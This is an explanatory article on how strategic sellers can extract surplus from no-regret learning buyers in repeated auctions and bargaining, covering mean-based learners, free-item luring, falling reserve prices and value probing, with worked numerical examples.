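# Can No-Regret Learning Agents Be Drained of Surplus When They Trade and Negotiate?

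## Repeated trade, surplus and regret

A no-regret learner is a rule for repeated choice that, over time, does nearly as well on average as its best single action in hindsight. Computer scientists and economists have studied such rules since the 1950s. They look attractive for trading because a buyer or seller can use one without forecasting prices or modeling the other side. Researchers have more recently studied how these rules fare when the other side knows the rule and plans against it. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) found that for several of the most common rules, a seller can take almost everything the buyer stood to gain.

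The question matters more now that people hand bidding, pricing and bargaining to software. Advertisers already let commercial tools choose their bids, and ordinary shoppers have begun to delegate too. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI has opened its Dots assistants to subscribers who pay $20 a month, and that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Dots run on large language models, and whether such agents behave like the no-regret learners in the theory is an empirical question, though the theory does make clear what to look for.

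### The trading model

One seller offers one item to one buyer in each of $T$ rounds, where $T$ is called the horizon. The item is worth $v$ to the buyer and costs the seller $c$. A sale at price $p$ creates a surplus of $v - c$, of which the buyer gets $v - p$ and the seller gets $p - c$. Without a sale, neither gains anything. Most of the theory sets $c = 0$, so the surplus is $v$ and the seller's income $p$ is its share of that surplus.

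In each round, the seller can post a price or use a more complex mechanism, a rule that sets the buyer's chance of getting the item and the payment for each possible bid. The buyer can always stay out, in which case it gets nothing and pays nothing. In most of the results, the buyer is the learner and the seller is the strategic counterparty, which knows or infers the buyer's learning rule and plans against it. The roles can also be reversed.

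The buyer picks its bid before it learns that round's terms, so it can't see the price first and refuse anything above $v$. Since a payment may go as high as the bid, a buyer who bids above its value can pay more than the item is worth to it. Okumura (2025), in *Robust Online Learning with Private Information*, defends this timing as a reasonable first approximation to online advertising auctions, where the payment rule stays unclear even to someone who has read the description. Braverman and colleagues note that search engines generally keep secret their formulas for reserve prices (the lowest bid that can win). A startup that is the only bidder on its own name may well face a reserve that depends on its past bids.

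### Fresh values and fixed values

How much a seller can learn about a buyer's value depends on how that value changes over time. In Braverman and colleagues' model, each round's value $v_t$ is drawn independently from a distribution that both sides know, and only the buyer sees the draw. Past values therefore carry no information about the current one, so the seller has nothing to discover. Any income beyond what a sensible fixed price would bring must come from the way the buyer learns.

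Okumura fixes the value once, before the first round. The buyer knows it, and the seller has only a belief about it. Every bid can therefore reveal information about the value, and a seller that works it out early can charge just below it in every remaining round.

Braverman and colleagues construct a no-regret rule for fresh values against which the seller can do no better than charge one well-chosen price throughout. Okumura proves that when the value is fixed, every no-regret rule exposes the buyer to losing nearly all the surplus. These results are compatible because the fresh-value model is mathematically equivalent to a crowd of buyers, each with its own fixed value, who arrive at random and whom the seller cannot tell apart. A fixed value therefore endangers the buyer only when the seller can recognise the same buyer from round to round.

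### External regret

Write $m_t$ for the seller's mechanism in round $t$, $a_t$ for the buyer's bid, and $u(a, m_t)$ for what a bid of $a$ would have earned the buyer in that round: its value if it gets the item, minus the payment. External regret is

$$R_T \;=\; \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a, m_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, m_t).$$

The first sum is the total the buyer would have earned by repeating the best single bid, chosen with hindsight, in every round. The second is what the buyer earned. A learning rule is no-regret if its expected $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$ for any sequence of mechanisms the seller picks, so regret per round shrinks to zero. When the buyer has a new value each round, the benchmark is the best fixed policy that assigns a bid to each value, and the buyer can run a separate copy of the learning rule for each value.

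A weaker standard, no-weak-regret, requires the same performance only when the other side draws its moves from one fixed distribution. This fits a market that does not react to the learner.

### Multiplicative weights and EXP3

The best-known no-regret rule is multiplicative weights. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) traces how researchers rediscovered it in machine learning, optimisation and game theory. The learner keeps a weight for each action and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round it multiplies each weight by $1 + \eta u$, where $u$ is what that action earned, or would have earned, and $\eta$ is a small step size.

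For example, suppose a buyer has a fixed value of 0.4 and three options: stay out, bid 0.2 or bid 0.3. A winning bidder pays its bid. All three weights start at 1, and $\eta$ is 0.5, which makes the changes easy to see but is far larger than anyone would use over a long horizon. In round 1 the seller accepts any bid of 0.2 or more. The three options would have earned 0, 0.2 and 0.1, so the weights become 1, 1.10 and 1.05, and the probabilities move from a third each to about 32%, 35% and 33%.

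In round 2 the seller raises its reserve to 0.3. The lower bid loses and earns nothing, the higher one earns 0.1 again, and the weights become 1, 1.10 and 1.1025. Either bid, used in both rounds, would have earned 0.2 in total. The buyer's expected earnings over the two rounds are about 0.133, so its regret is about 0.067. If the reserve stays at 0.3, the buyer will have about an 85% chance of bidding 0.3 in round 51.

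Arora, Hazan and Kale prove that, for $n$ actions with payoffs between −1 and 1, regret over $T$ rounds stays below $\eta T + (\ln n)/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With the best step size, this bound becomes $2\sqrt{T \ln n}$. For three actions, that is at most about 210 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.021 per round, and 0.002 per round over a million rounds. The learner must choose its actions randomly, because Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, shows that an opponent who can predict every move of a deterministic rule can make it lose every round, even though some fixed action would have lost only rarely.

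Multiplicative weights requires the payoff that every option would have earned. EXP3 is a version for bidders who see only the result of the bid they made. It divides the observed payoff by the probability with which it chose that action, and records zero for all the others. In round 2 above, the buyer bids 0.3 with probability one third. When it does, it earns 0.1 and records 0.3; otherwise it records 0 for that bid. The estimate therefore averages 0.1, the bid's true payoff. EXP3 then updates its weights as if these estimates were real payoffs. Because the estimates are noisy, regret with $K$ actions grows like $\sqrt{KT \log K}$ instead of $\sqrt{T \log K}$.

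Both rules weight each action by its total past payoff, so their usual versions almost never pick an action whose total is clearly below the best one's. Rules with this property are called mean-based, and a seller can exploit it.

### Why the guarantee looks like protection

Arora, Hazan and Kale write that the analysis behind multiplicative weights "makes no assumption about the sequence of events". Events may even depend on the learner's current weights. Readers may naturally take this as a guarantee against a hostile seller.

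No-regret learning does give a buyer some protection. The buyer can always earn zero by staying out, so its average payoff cannot end up meaningfully below zero. The protection is complete in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that in these games, no opponent of a no-regret learner can get more than it would under optimal play. This result does not cover trade, which is not zero-sum because a failed deal destroys surplus that the two sides could have shared. The guarantee of roughly zero also does not rule out a buyer losing its entire gain from trade, since that would leave it with a payoff of exactly zero.

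The gap lies in the first sum of the regret formula, which scores the alternative bid $a$ against the mechanisms $m_1, \dots, m_T$ that the seller actually used. The seller chose those mechanisms in response to the buyer's bids and would have chosen others had the buyer bid differently. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) describe the benchmark as the payoff of a player who secretly plays one sequence of actions while the adversary reacts to another, which they call "not a feasible situation".

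The proof uses an adversary who responds only to the learner's first move, and the same idea applies to trade. Suppose a buyer who values a good at 0.4 can bid 0.1 or 0.4 in each round, and a winning bidder pays the seller's price. The seller charges 0.1 in the first round. In every later round, the seller charges 0.1 if the buyer's first bid was 0.1, and 0.4 if it was 0.4. A buyer who opens with 0.4 therefore earns 0.3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Its external regret is zero, because either bid would have earned 0.3 in the first round and nothing at the later price of 0.4. Yet a buyer who bid 0.1 throughout would have earned 0.3 in every round, or 3,000 over 10,000 rounds.

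Arora, Dekel and Tewari call this second kind of shortfall policy regret. It compares the learner's earnings with what a fixed action would have earned after the other side had reacted to it. Policy regret is the more meaningful measure, but they prove that for any learning rule, some adaptive adversary forces it to grow in proportion to $T$. The learner can avoid this if the adversary remembers only the last few rounds, by holding each action for longer than that memory so that most of what it observes reflects the action it is testing. A seller that keeps records, however, is not limited to remembering recent rounds. They also point out that a rule can achieve low external regret by provoking the other side into making every alternative look equally bad.

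This matters more when the other side is watching the learner closely. Slivkins notes that the usual benchmark remains meaningful where the learner's own actions barely change what its best action would have earned. That may be true of one small bidder among thousands, but it is not true of a bidder whom the auctioneer can single out.

### Three yardsticks of loss

Suppose the buyer values the item at 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability, and buys even when the price equals its value. (A real seller would set the price slightly lower.) The total surplus averages 0.3 per round.

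Myerson revenue is the most a seller can earn per round from a fully rational buyer when the seller knows only the distribution of the buyer's values. It equals $\max_p \, p \cdot \Pr[v \ge p]$, where $p$ is the price and $v$ is the buyer's value. A price of 0.2 always sells and a price of 0.4 sells half the time, so both earn an average of 0.2 per round. Any price in between earns less, so Myerson revenue is 0.2. Under full extraction, the seller takes almost the whole surplus, which is 0.2 when the buyer's value is low and 0.4 when it is high, for an average of 0.3.

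| Outcome | Seller's income if value is 0.2 | Seller's income if value is 0.4 | Seller's average | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fixed price of 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Full extraction | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

The difference between 0.2 and 0.3 is modest, but other distributions can make the gap arbitrarily large. Braverman and colleagues give an example with values up to $H$ in which Myerson revenue is 1 and the average value is about $\ln H$, which is nearly 7 when $H$ is 1,000.

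The Stackelberg value is the more general benchmark, and it applies to games other than trade. It is what a player earns by committing to one strategy, possibly a random one, to which the other side best responds. Deng and colleagues prove that under mild conditions a strategic player can get within any small margin of this value against every no-regret learner. For example, a seller who knows the buyer values the good at 0.4 can post a price of 0.39 in every round. Each refusal costs the buyer 0.01 compared with always buying, so a no-regret learner can refuse in only a vanishing share of rounds. A thinner margin requires a longer horizon. If the seller knows only the distribution of the buyer's values, the best price it can commit to earns Myerson revenue. A seller facing a no-regret buyer can therefore count on roughly Myerson revenue without exploiting how the buyer learns, and can earn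 at most the full surplus.

Full extraction is hard when the buyer's private value is fixed, because the seller needs a single strategy that earns close to 0.2 from a buyer who values the good at 0.2 and close to 0.4 from one who values it at 0.4, without knowing the value at the start. Okumura calls a learning rule unsafe if such a strategy exists for every sufficiently long horizon, and partially safe otherwise. Partial safety is a weak property. It does not guarantee every buyer a gain, since a fixed price of 0.4 still leaves the high-value buyer with nothing, and even a buyer who never trades satisfies it.

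## Luring a learning buyer with cheap offers and then overcharging

A seller facing a buyer whose value is redrawn each round can beat Myerson revenue only by exploiting how the buyer learns. Braverman and colleagues devised an attack that works on any buyer that judges each bid by its total past payoff. The seller gives items away to make one bid look good, then charges for that bid until the buyer stops making it.

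### Learners that follow past totals

Let $\sigma_{i,t}$ be the total payoff that action $i$ would have earned in rounds 1 to $t$. A learning rule is $\gamma$-mean-based if, whenever

$$\sigma_{i,t} < \sigma_{j,t} - \gamma T$$

for some other action $j$, the rule picks $i$ in round $t$ with probability at most $\gamma$. It is mean-based if $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as the horizon $T$ grows. The gap that matters is thus a small fraction of the horizon, and the learner is free to do anything when the totals are closer. Braverman and colleagues prove that the property survives when the buyer runs a separate copy of the rule for each value.

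Multiplicative weights fits the definition because, for small step sizes $\eta$, the weight of action $i$ is about $e^{\eta \sigma_i}$. An action that trails the leader by $g$ has $e^{-\eta g}$ times the leader's weight, so the learner picks it with at most that probability. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the best step size is about 0.0105, and an action that trails by 500, or 5% of the horizon, has at most a 0.5% chance of being picked. Over a million rounds, the gap has to be 5,000 for the same probability, but that is only 0.5% of the horizon.

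Follow-the-perturbed-leader, another standard rule, adds a random bonus to each action's total past payoff and picks the action with the highest sum. If the bonuses are exponentially distributed with mean $1/\eta$, an action that trails the leader by $g$ can be picked only if its bonus exceeds $g$, which again has probability $e^{-\eta g}$.

EXP3 is harder to analyse because it has only estimates of the totals. Braverman and colleagues analyse a version that picks every action with probability at least $T^{-1/4}$, which limits how far off a single estimate can be. Over many rounds the errors mostly cancel, so the estimated totals stay close to the true ones and the weights rule out actions with clearly lower totals, as before. The minimum probability is 10% at 10,000 rounds and about 3% at a million, and it also goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

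### Free items first, full price later

In Braverman and colleagues' main example, the buyer's value has a 50% chance of being 1/4 in each round, and a 25% chance each of being 1/2 or 1. The average value is 1/2, so the seller could earn at most $T/2$ over $T$ rounds. A fixed price of 1/4 always sells, a price of 1/2 sells half the time, and a price of 1 sells a quarter of the time. Each earns $T/4$, and no other fixed price earns more.

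The seller instead allows two bids, 0 and 1. A buyer who bids 0 gets nothing and pays nothing. A bid of 1 always wins the item, which is free in the first half of the game and costs 1 in the second half. With $T$ = 12,000 rounds, the price rises after round 6,000. The table shows the total payoff from bidding 1, calculated as if the buyer had the same value in every round. In the actual game, each value has its own copy of the rule, which is used only in the rounds with that value. This scales down the copy's totals but doesn't change their order.

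| Buyer's value | Total after round 6,000 | Total after round 8,000 | Total after round 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,500 | 0 | −3,000 |
| 1/2 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

During the free half, bidding 1 beats staying out at every value, so the buyer always bids 1. After round 6,000, a buyer with value 1/4 loses 3/4 on each purchase but keeps bidding 1, because that bid has a credit of 1,500 from the free half. The credit lasts 2,000 rounds, so the buyer stays out at that value from round 8,000. With value 1/2, the loss is 1/2 per purchase and the credit is 3,000, which lasts exactly until the end. With value 1, the buyer breaks even on each purchase in the second half and never has a reason to stop.

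The seller earns nothing in the first 6,000 rounds. In the next 2,000 rounds, it sells every time at a price of 1, earning 2,000. In the last 4,000, it sells only when the buyer's value is 1/2 or 1, which is half the time, earning another 2,000. Its total revenue is 4,000, or $T/3$, compared with 3,000 from the best fixed price.

The buyer has no regret. With value 1/2, it ends with a total of zero, the same as if it had always bid 0 or always bid 1. Its policy regret is also zero, because the seller sets the whole price schedule in advance and never reacts to a bid. The buyer's mistake was to keep bidding 1 after the price rose. Neither measure counts this mistake, because both compare the buyer only with a single bid repeated throughout. If the buyer with value 1/2 had stopped bidding 1 at round 8,000, as it did with value 1/4, it would have kept 2,000. Braverman and colleagues build their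 resistant learning rule on that comparison.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) attributes this weakness to the learner's reliance on "stale cumulative averages" and describes a small game without prices in which a learner can be exploited the same way. The other player makes an action attractive to the learner for half the rounds and then switches, earning about 1 per round, whereas committing to one strategy would earn 0. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) shows that multiplicative weights resists this kind of seller if it learns how to divide the range of possible values among the bids, so the update formula alone does not cause the weakness.

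### Closing the gap with more options

The two-bid auction leaves 2,000 of the possible 6,000 uncollected. Of this, 1,500 stays with the buyer in rounds when its value is 1, and 500 disappears because the buyer stops buying at value 1/4 in the last third. Braverman and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 says that a more elaborate schedule can collect almost all of it. For any constant $\varepsilon > 0$, the seller has a strategy that earns at least

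$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[v]\,T - o(T)$$

from any mean-based buyer, where $\mathbb{E}[v]$ is the buyer's average value and $o(T)$ is a term that becomes negligible relative to $T$.

The seller offers many versions of the high bid. Each version at first provides no item and charges nothing, then gives the item away for a while, and then charges 1 until the end. The next version's free period starts when the previous version starts to charge.

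Suppose each free period takes up 5% of the rounds that remain when it starts. Over 12,000 rounds, the first version is free for 600 rounds and the second for the next 570. A buyer with value 1/2 builds up a credit of 300 on the first version. Once that version costs 1, its credit falls by 1/2 per round, while the credit of the second version, now free, rises by 1/2 per round. After 300 rounds, both credits equal 150. The buyer pays 1 per round for those 300 rounds, then switches to the second version and gets the item free for the remaining 270 rounds of its free period. Then the second version stops being free and the cycle repeats.

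With value 1/4, the credits meet after 150 rounds, so the buyer pays in about a quarter of the rounds instead of half. In general, a buyer with value $v$ gets the item in every round and pays 1 in roughly a fraction $v$ of them, so its average payment is close to $v$. The seller never has to learn the value, so the same schedule works for every distribution of values. With value 1, the second version never catches up, and the buyer pays 1 from round 601 to the end.

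A seller can guarantee at least 90% of the surplus, apart from the $o(T)$ term, by using a 5% free period and 59 versions. If the seller knows that the value is never below 1/4, 44 versions are enough.

### The objection that the auction is unnatural

The attack works only if a buyer with value 1/4 is willing to bid 1. In the usual first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, and second-price auction, where the winner pays the next-highest bid, bidding above one's value is never better than bidding exactly that value. A buyer can therefore rule out such bids, and the free items cannot then lead it to overbid. Braverman and colleagues say their auction is unnatural and looks nothing like the formats search engines use.

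They also consider the objection that a buyer who keeps paying above its value is plainly irrational. They reply that the buyer cannot know whether the overcharging will continue or is a passing anomaly. This is a fair defence of a learner that has only past payoffs to go on, but a buyer needs no forecast to follow a rule against bidding above its value. The buyer also loses nothing by following this rule in ordinary auctions, so it is an obvious safeguard to build into bidding software.

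Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller can take nearly all the surplus even from a mean-based buyer that never overbids, if the auction rules can make a higher bid less likely to win. If higher bids always win at least as often and cost at least as much as lower ones, never overbidding does limit the buyer's loss, but the seller can still earn more than Myerson revenue.

### Falling reserve prices

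In the same example, the buyer can now stay out, bid 1/4 or bid 1/2, but it never bids above its value. If it wins, it pays its bid. The reserve price is 1/2 for the first 4,000 of the 12,000 rounds and 1/4 after that.

A buyer with value 1/4 buys at 1/4 in the last 8,000 rounds. A buyer with value 1/2 pays 1/2 for the first 4,000 rounds and gains nothing (a real seller would charge slightly less to keep it buying). It switches to bidding 1/4 almost as soon as that bid starts to win, because the lower bid immediately has the higher total gain.

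With value 1, the buyer gains 1/2 per round from bidding 1/2, so that bid has a total gain of 2,000 when the reserve falls. Bidding 1/4 would now gain 3/4 per round, but its total starts at zero and would need all 8,000 remaining rounds to match the total for bidding 1/2, with both at 6,000. The buyer therefore keeps paying 1/2 until the end, even though it could have bought the item for 1/4 once the reserve fell.

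Weighted by how often each value occurs, the seller's revenue is 1,000 from value 1/4, 1,000 from value 1/2 and 1,500 from value 1. The total of 3,500, or $7T/24$, is more than the 3,000 from a fixed price but less than the 4,000 from the free-item auction. The buyer gets the item in every round when its value is 1/2 or 1, but it pays an average of 1/3 at value 1/2 and 1/2 at value 1. A rational buyer with value 1 would never accept this, because it could act as if its value were 1/2 and pay less for the same item.

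Braverman and colleagues calculate the best the seller can do against such a buyer with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Number the possible values $v_1 < v_2 < \dots$, and let $q_i$ be the probability of value $v_i$. Let $x_i$ be the share of rounds in which a buyer with that value gets the item, and $u_i$ its average gain. The program is

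$$\max \sum_i q_i\,(v_i x_i - u_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i \ge (v_i - v_j)\,x_j \ \text{ for } j < i, \quad u_i \ge 0, \quad 0 \le x_i \le 1.$$

The objective is the seller's average revenue. The first constraint comes from the no-regret guarantee, under which a buyer with value $v_i$ must do at least as well as it would by always bidding $v_j$. With that bid, it would pay at most $v_j$ per item and win at least as often as a buyer with value $v_j$ that never bids above $v_j$.

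For a rational buyer, the constraint would be $u_i \ge (v_i - v_j)x_j + u_j$, because it could copy everything a buyer with value $v_j$ does, including switching to a cheaper bid later. The learner compares its results only with those of fixed bids, so $u_j$ drops out. In the example, the buyer gains 1/6 per round when its value is 1/2. Restoring $u_j$ would raise its gain at value 1 from 1/2 to 2/3 and cut the seller's revenue by 1/24 per round, from 7/24 to 1/4, which would eliminate the seller's entire advantage over a fixed price.

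If higher bids win at least as often as lower ones, no seller can earn more than the program's value from a no-regret buyer that never overbids. Against a mean-based buyer of this kind, a first-price auction with a falling reserve earns revenue arbitrarily close to that value. How far the program's value exceeds the Myerson revenue depends on the distribution. For the distribution with Myerson revenue of 1 and an average value of about $\ln H$, where $H$ is the highest possible value, the program's value grows like $\ln \ln H$. When $H$ is 1,000, Braverman and colleagues' proof gives an upper bound of about 3.1. A ban on overbidding can therefore save the buyer a lot of money, but the buyer may still pay several times what a rational buyer would.

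This second attack is more worrying in practice because it needs only a reserve price that starts high and then falls, which an advertiser could easily mistake for an ordinary price cut. It works without free items or bids above value.

### Several competing buyers

With more than one buyer, the seller can't give the item away freely, because collecting the full surplus requires selling to whoever values the item most in each round. Buyers with different values must therefore make different bids. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) proves that full extraction is still possible when any number of mean-based buyers draw their values independently from the same distribution. The seller can then earn as close as it likes to the highest value in each round, on average.

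The auction runs in phases. In the first half of each phase, the seller holds an ordinary second-price auction, where each buyer does best by choosing the option meant for its value. In the second half, the winner also pays a surcharge of twice the difference between the top two bids. Suppose two buyers have values of 0.3 and 0.1. The first buyer wins and pays 0.1 in the first half, then 0.5 in the second, including a surcharge of 0.4. Its average payment is 0.3, equal to its value. It keeps choosing the same option despite the surcharge because of the gains that option earned in the first half.

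Meanwhile, the neighbouring option catches up with the buyer's current one. When the two are level, the seller ends the phase, and the buyer switches to the neighbouring option for the next. The early phases serve only to separate the buyers by value, and they bring in less than the full surplus. With four possible values, 40 phases are enough to keep this loss to about 10%. Cai and colleagues call the auction "fairly impractical" and do not offer it as a guide for sellers.

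The results on falling reserves only partly carry over to several buyers. Cai and colleagues extend the linear program to this case, and every possible auction still satisfies its constraints, but some solutions that satisfy them do not correspond to any auction. Even with two buyers, the best falling-reserve auction is not always the best auction overall. When the allowed bids are exactly the possible values, averaging two achievable outcomes can give one that no auction achieves, so no linear program can describe the set of achievable outcomes. Their paper therefore leaves open how much a seller can take from several careful buyers at once.

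### Sellers that do not know the distribution

The staggered schedule for a single buyer works for any distribution, but the buyer's values must come from the same distribution in every round. If the distribution changes, the buyer may want the item mostly when its preferred version is free. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Prior-Free Dynamic Auctions with Low Regret Buyers*, note that the schedule earns almost nothing on some sequences of values. They design a replacement that collects nearly the full surplus from a mean-based buyer even if an adversary picks the values.

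In the simplest case, the buyer's value for the item is either 1 or 2. One option sells the item in every round for slightly less than 2. The others take turns, each active for one short window. Each of these temporary options is free at first, then costs 1 for most of its window, and costs 2 at the end. With value 1, the buyer builds up gains from an option in its free rounds, keeps choosing it at a price of 1, and loses the gains in the final rounds. With value 2, the small discount on the permanent option adds up over the whole game. Each window is short compared with the time already elapsed, so no temporary option builds up enough gains to compete. The buyer therefore pays close to its value in almost every round, whichever value it has.

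For values between 0 and 1, the seller needs on the order of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^3$ options to keep its loss to about $\varepsilon$ per round. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is around 2,300 before constant factors. Deng and colleagues prove that any schedule fixed in advance needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ options, even if the values come from one unknown distribution. Needing many options is an obstacle for the seller because the buyer needs time to try each one. If there are nearly as many options as rounds, the no-regret guarantee puts no useful limit on the buyer's regret, and the seller can no longer predict the buyer's behaviour.

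They also study buyers that never overbid. Braverman and colleagues' seller must know the distribution of the buyer's values to set its falling reserve, but a seller that knows only that values lie between 1 and $H$ can lower its reserve by a constant percentage each round until it reaches 1. This guarantees a share of the surplus on the order of $\ln\ln H/\ln H$, the best order that any seller can guarantee across all distributions on that range, even if it knows which one it faces.

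When an adversary picks the values, the guaranteed share falls to $1/(1+\ln H)$, or about 13% when $H$ is 1,000. The seller gets this share by running the same auction with a random reserve price in every round, which would earn just as much from a rational buyer. So the paper's best guarantee for buyers that never overbid and whose values follow no pattern does not rely on exploiting their learning.

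## Probing a learner's private value and holding out

Free items and falling reserves exploit a buyer's reliance on past totals. A seller doesn't need these tactics when the buyer's value is fixed. A no-regret learner must eventually accept any profitable offer that is repeated for long enough, so the other side can make an offer that leaves the learner little profit and wait. If the other side doesn't know how much the learner would pay, it can find out by watching which offers the learner comes to accept.

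### A repeated offer of 1%

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a pie worth 1. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer offers 1% in each of $T$ = 1,000,000 rounds. The responder uses multiplicative weights with step size $\eta = \sqrt{\ln 2/T}$, or about 0.00083, which gives the lowest regret bound for two actions.

Both weights start at 1. Refusing earns nothing, so its weight stays at 1. Accepting earns 0.01 per round, so after $t$ rounds its weight is

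$$(1 + 0.01\,\eta)^t \approx e^{0.01\,\eta t}.$$

The responder accepts with 90% probability once this weight reaches 9, which happens at

$$t = \frac{\ln 9}{0.01\,\eta} \approx \frac{2.197}{0.00000833} \approx 264{,}000.$$

Over the whole game, the responder refuses about 83,000 offers. It earns about 9,200 in total, and the proposer earns about 908,000. The responder's regret is about 830, or 0.0008 per round, so the learning rule's guarantee holds. A longer horizon helps the proposer, because the wait for acceptance grows only with $\sqrt{T}$. Over 100 million rounds, acceptance reaches 90% after 2.6 million rounds, less than 3% of the game.

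The same logic applies to other repeated games. A no-regret learner that faces the same action in every round converges to a best response to it (*Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, 2025). People bargain differently. In experiments, human proposers generally offer between 20% and 50% (Kamp, Liebman and Fish, *Last-Iterate Convergence of No-Regret Learning for Equilibria in Bargaining Games*, 2025).

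Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't get more than its Stackelberg value from a no-regret learner with only two actions, so the proposer would gain nothing here by luring the responder. But this limit barely protects the responder, since the proposer's Stackelberg value is almost the whole pie.

### Finding the value, then charging it

The proposer in this game knows the size of the pie, but a seller often doesn't know what its item is worth to the buyer. In *Robust Learning with Private Information*, a revised version of the 2025 paper, Okumura (2026) proves that the seller can learn this value and still take nearly all of it. Theorem 1 covers every no-regret rule and any finite set of possible values $v_1 < \dots < v_n$. For any margin $\varepsilon > 0$ and any sufficiently long horizon, the seller has a single strategy under which a buyer with any of these values $v_i$ pays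 at least $v_i - \varepsilon$ per round on average.

Suppose the buyer's value for the item is 0.2 or 0.4, and payments can't exceed 0.5. The seller first runs a test in which one bid buys the item at 0.3, halfway between the two values, and every other bid gets nothing. Each time they buy, a high-value buyer gains 0.1 and a low-value buyer loses 0.1. If the buyer buys in at least half of the test rounds, the seller concludes that the value is 0.4, and otherwise that it is 0.2. It then charges slightly less than that value in all remaining rounds. With more than two possible values, the seller runs one test between each pair of neighbouring values, starting with the highest price. It settles on the higher value in the highest-priced test where the buyer bought in at least half of the rounds.

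The difficulty in the proof is that a no-regret guarantee covers only the whole game, so a learner might behave oddly during the test and make up for it later. Okumura therefore imagines a second seller that runs the same test and then stops trading for good. Every bid earns zero after that, so the buyer can't make up for its mistakes. Its regret at the end of the game equals its regret from the test, which must stay within the rule's bound, $R$. The buyer can't tell the two sellers apart during the test, so it behaves the same way with both.

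A wrong move is a refusal by a high-value buyer or a purchase by a low-value one, and each costs the buyer 0.1. The expected number of wrong moves is therefore at most $R/0.1$. The seller misjudges the value only if at least about half of the $N$ test rounds are wrong moves. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, the chance of this is at most $(R/0.1)/(N/2)$. To keep it below $\delta$, the seller needs a test of

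$$N = \frac{2R}{0.1\,\delta}$$

rounds. Since $R$ grows more slowly than $T$, so does the test.

In this example, Okumura's regret bound for EXP3 with two actions is $\sqrt{4T\ln 2}$, or about 1,665 over a million rounds. With an error probability of 0.1, the test lasts about 333,000 rounds, a third of the game. In a game of 100 million rounds, it lasts about 3.3 million, or about 3%.

These figures are upper bounds from a proof that covers every learner with the same regret bound, however slowly it reacts. EXP3 reacts much faster. With the step size in Okumura's version and a million rounds, a high-value buyer's odds of buying rise by about 0.009% per round on average. If we ignore the noise in its estimates, the buyer would be buying 90% of the time after about 24,000 rounds. By then, a low-value buyer would be buying about 6% of the time, so the seller could easily tell the two apart.

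A long test also delays the seller's later sales to a low-value buyer. Each purchase at 0.3 during the test would have lost this buyer 0.1, and if the price then falls to 0.19, buying gains only 0.01 per round. A buyer that follows past totals therefore needs about ten times the length of the test before buying looks as good as staying out. That is 240,000 rounds after a test of 24,000, and after a test of 333,000 it is far longer than the rest of a million-round game. The seller can shorten the delay with a bigger discount, and the delay becomes negligible over a long enough horizon.

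The strategy works whatever the seller believes about how likely each value is. Okumura also proves that if every value has some chance of occurring, any seller strategy that earns close to the highest possible revenue leaves the buyer with an average gain near zero, whatever its value. A buyer with a positive value still gets the item in almost every round. A high-value buyer has the most to lose, since it would have kept half of its surplus if the seller had charged everyone a fixed price of 0.2.

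A buyer that doesn't know its own value is no safer. Okumura considers a buyer whose value for the item varies randomly around a fixed average and who sees each round's value only after getting the item. An advertiser is in this position if it learns what an ad is worth from the sales that follow. The seller can still collect nearly the average value, whichever no-regret rule the buyer uses.

Two defences against luring don't help here. Refusing to bid above its value doesn't protect a learner from a seller that ends up charging just below that value. Using a rule with no swap regret doesn't protect it either, because such rules are also no-regret rules and Theorem 1 applies to them.

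### Rules designed for stable markets

Some popular learning rules guarantee only no-weak-regret, meaning that they do well if the seller's terms come from one fixed distribution. Theorem 1 does not apply to them, but Okumura shows that three of them also fail against an adaptive seller.

A buyer using UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each action's average payoff, with larger bonuses for actions it has tried less often, and picks the action with the highest sum. To find the buyer's value, the seller gives the item away whenever the buyer makes one particular bid in the first $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, and gives nothing for any other action. The buyer still stays out occasionally, because the bonus for staying out grows relative to the bonus for buying. It stays out less often if it values the item more.

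In a long enough test, the number of times the buyer stays out is inversely proportional to the square of its value. In a game of a million rounds, the test lasts only 1,000 rounds, which is too short for this relationship to hold. With two actions and the same limit on payments as before, a buyer with value 0.2 stays out about 170 times, and one with value 0.4 about 70 times. The seller can then charge just below the buyer's value, and a buyer using UCB keeps buying because each purchase still brings a small gain.

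Uniform exploration tries every action a set number of times, then uses the one with the best average for the rest of the game. Over a million rounds with two actions, Okumura's version tries each about 24,000 times. The seller gives the item away during these trials and then charges the maximum price, 0.5. By then the buyer has committed to buying, so it pays that price in all of the remaining 952,000 rounds. A buyer that values the item at 0.4 gains about 9,600 from the free items and then loses about 95,200. If it values the item at 0.2, its net loss is about 281,000.

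Successive elimination cycles through the actions and permanently drops any action whose plausible payoffs all lie below another's. During a free trial, a buyer with value 0.4 eliminates the option of staying out after trying each action about 560 times, and a buyer with value 0.2 does so after about 2,240. Buying is then the only action left, and the seller can raise the price to 0.5.

The seller earns more than the entire surplus against both of these rules, because neither gives the learner a way to leave when terms get worse. Okumura therefore proposes a rule called explore-exploit-punish, in which the learner tests each action, settles on the best, and stops trading if terms become worse than those it tested.

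### Why a far-sighted buyer would refuse

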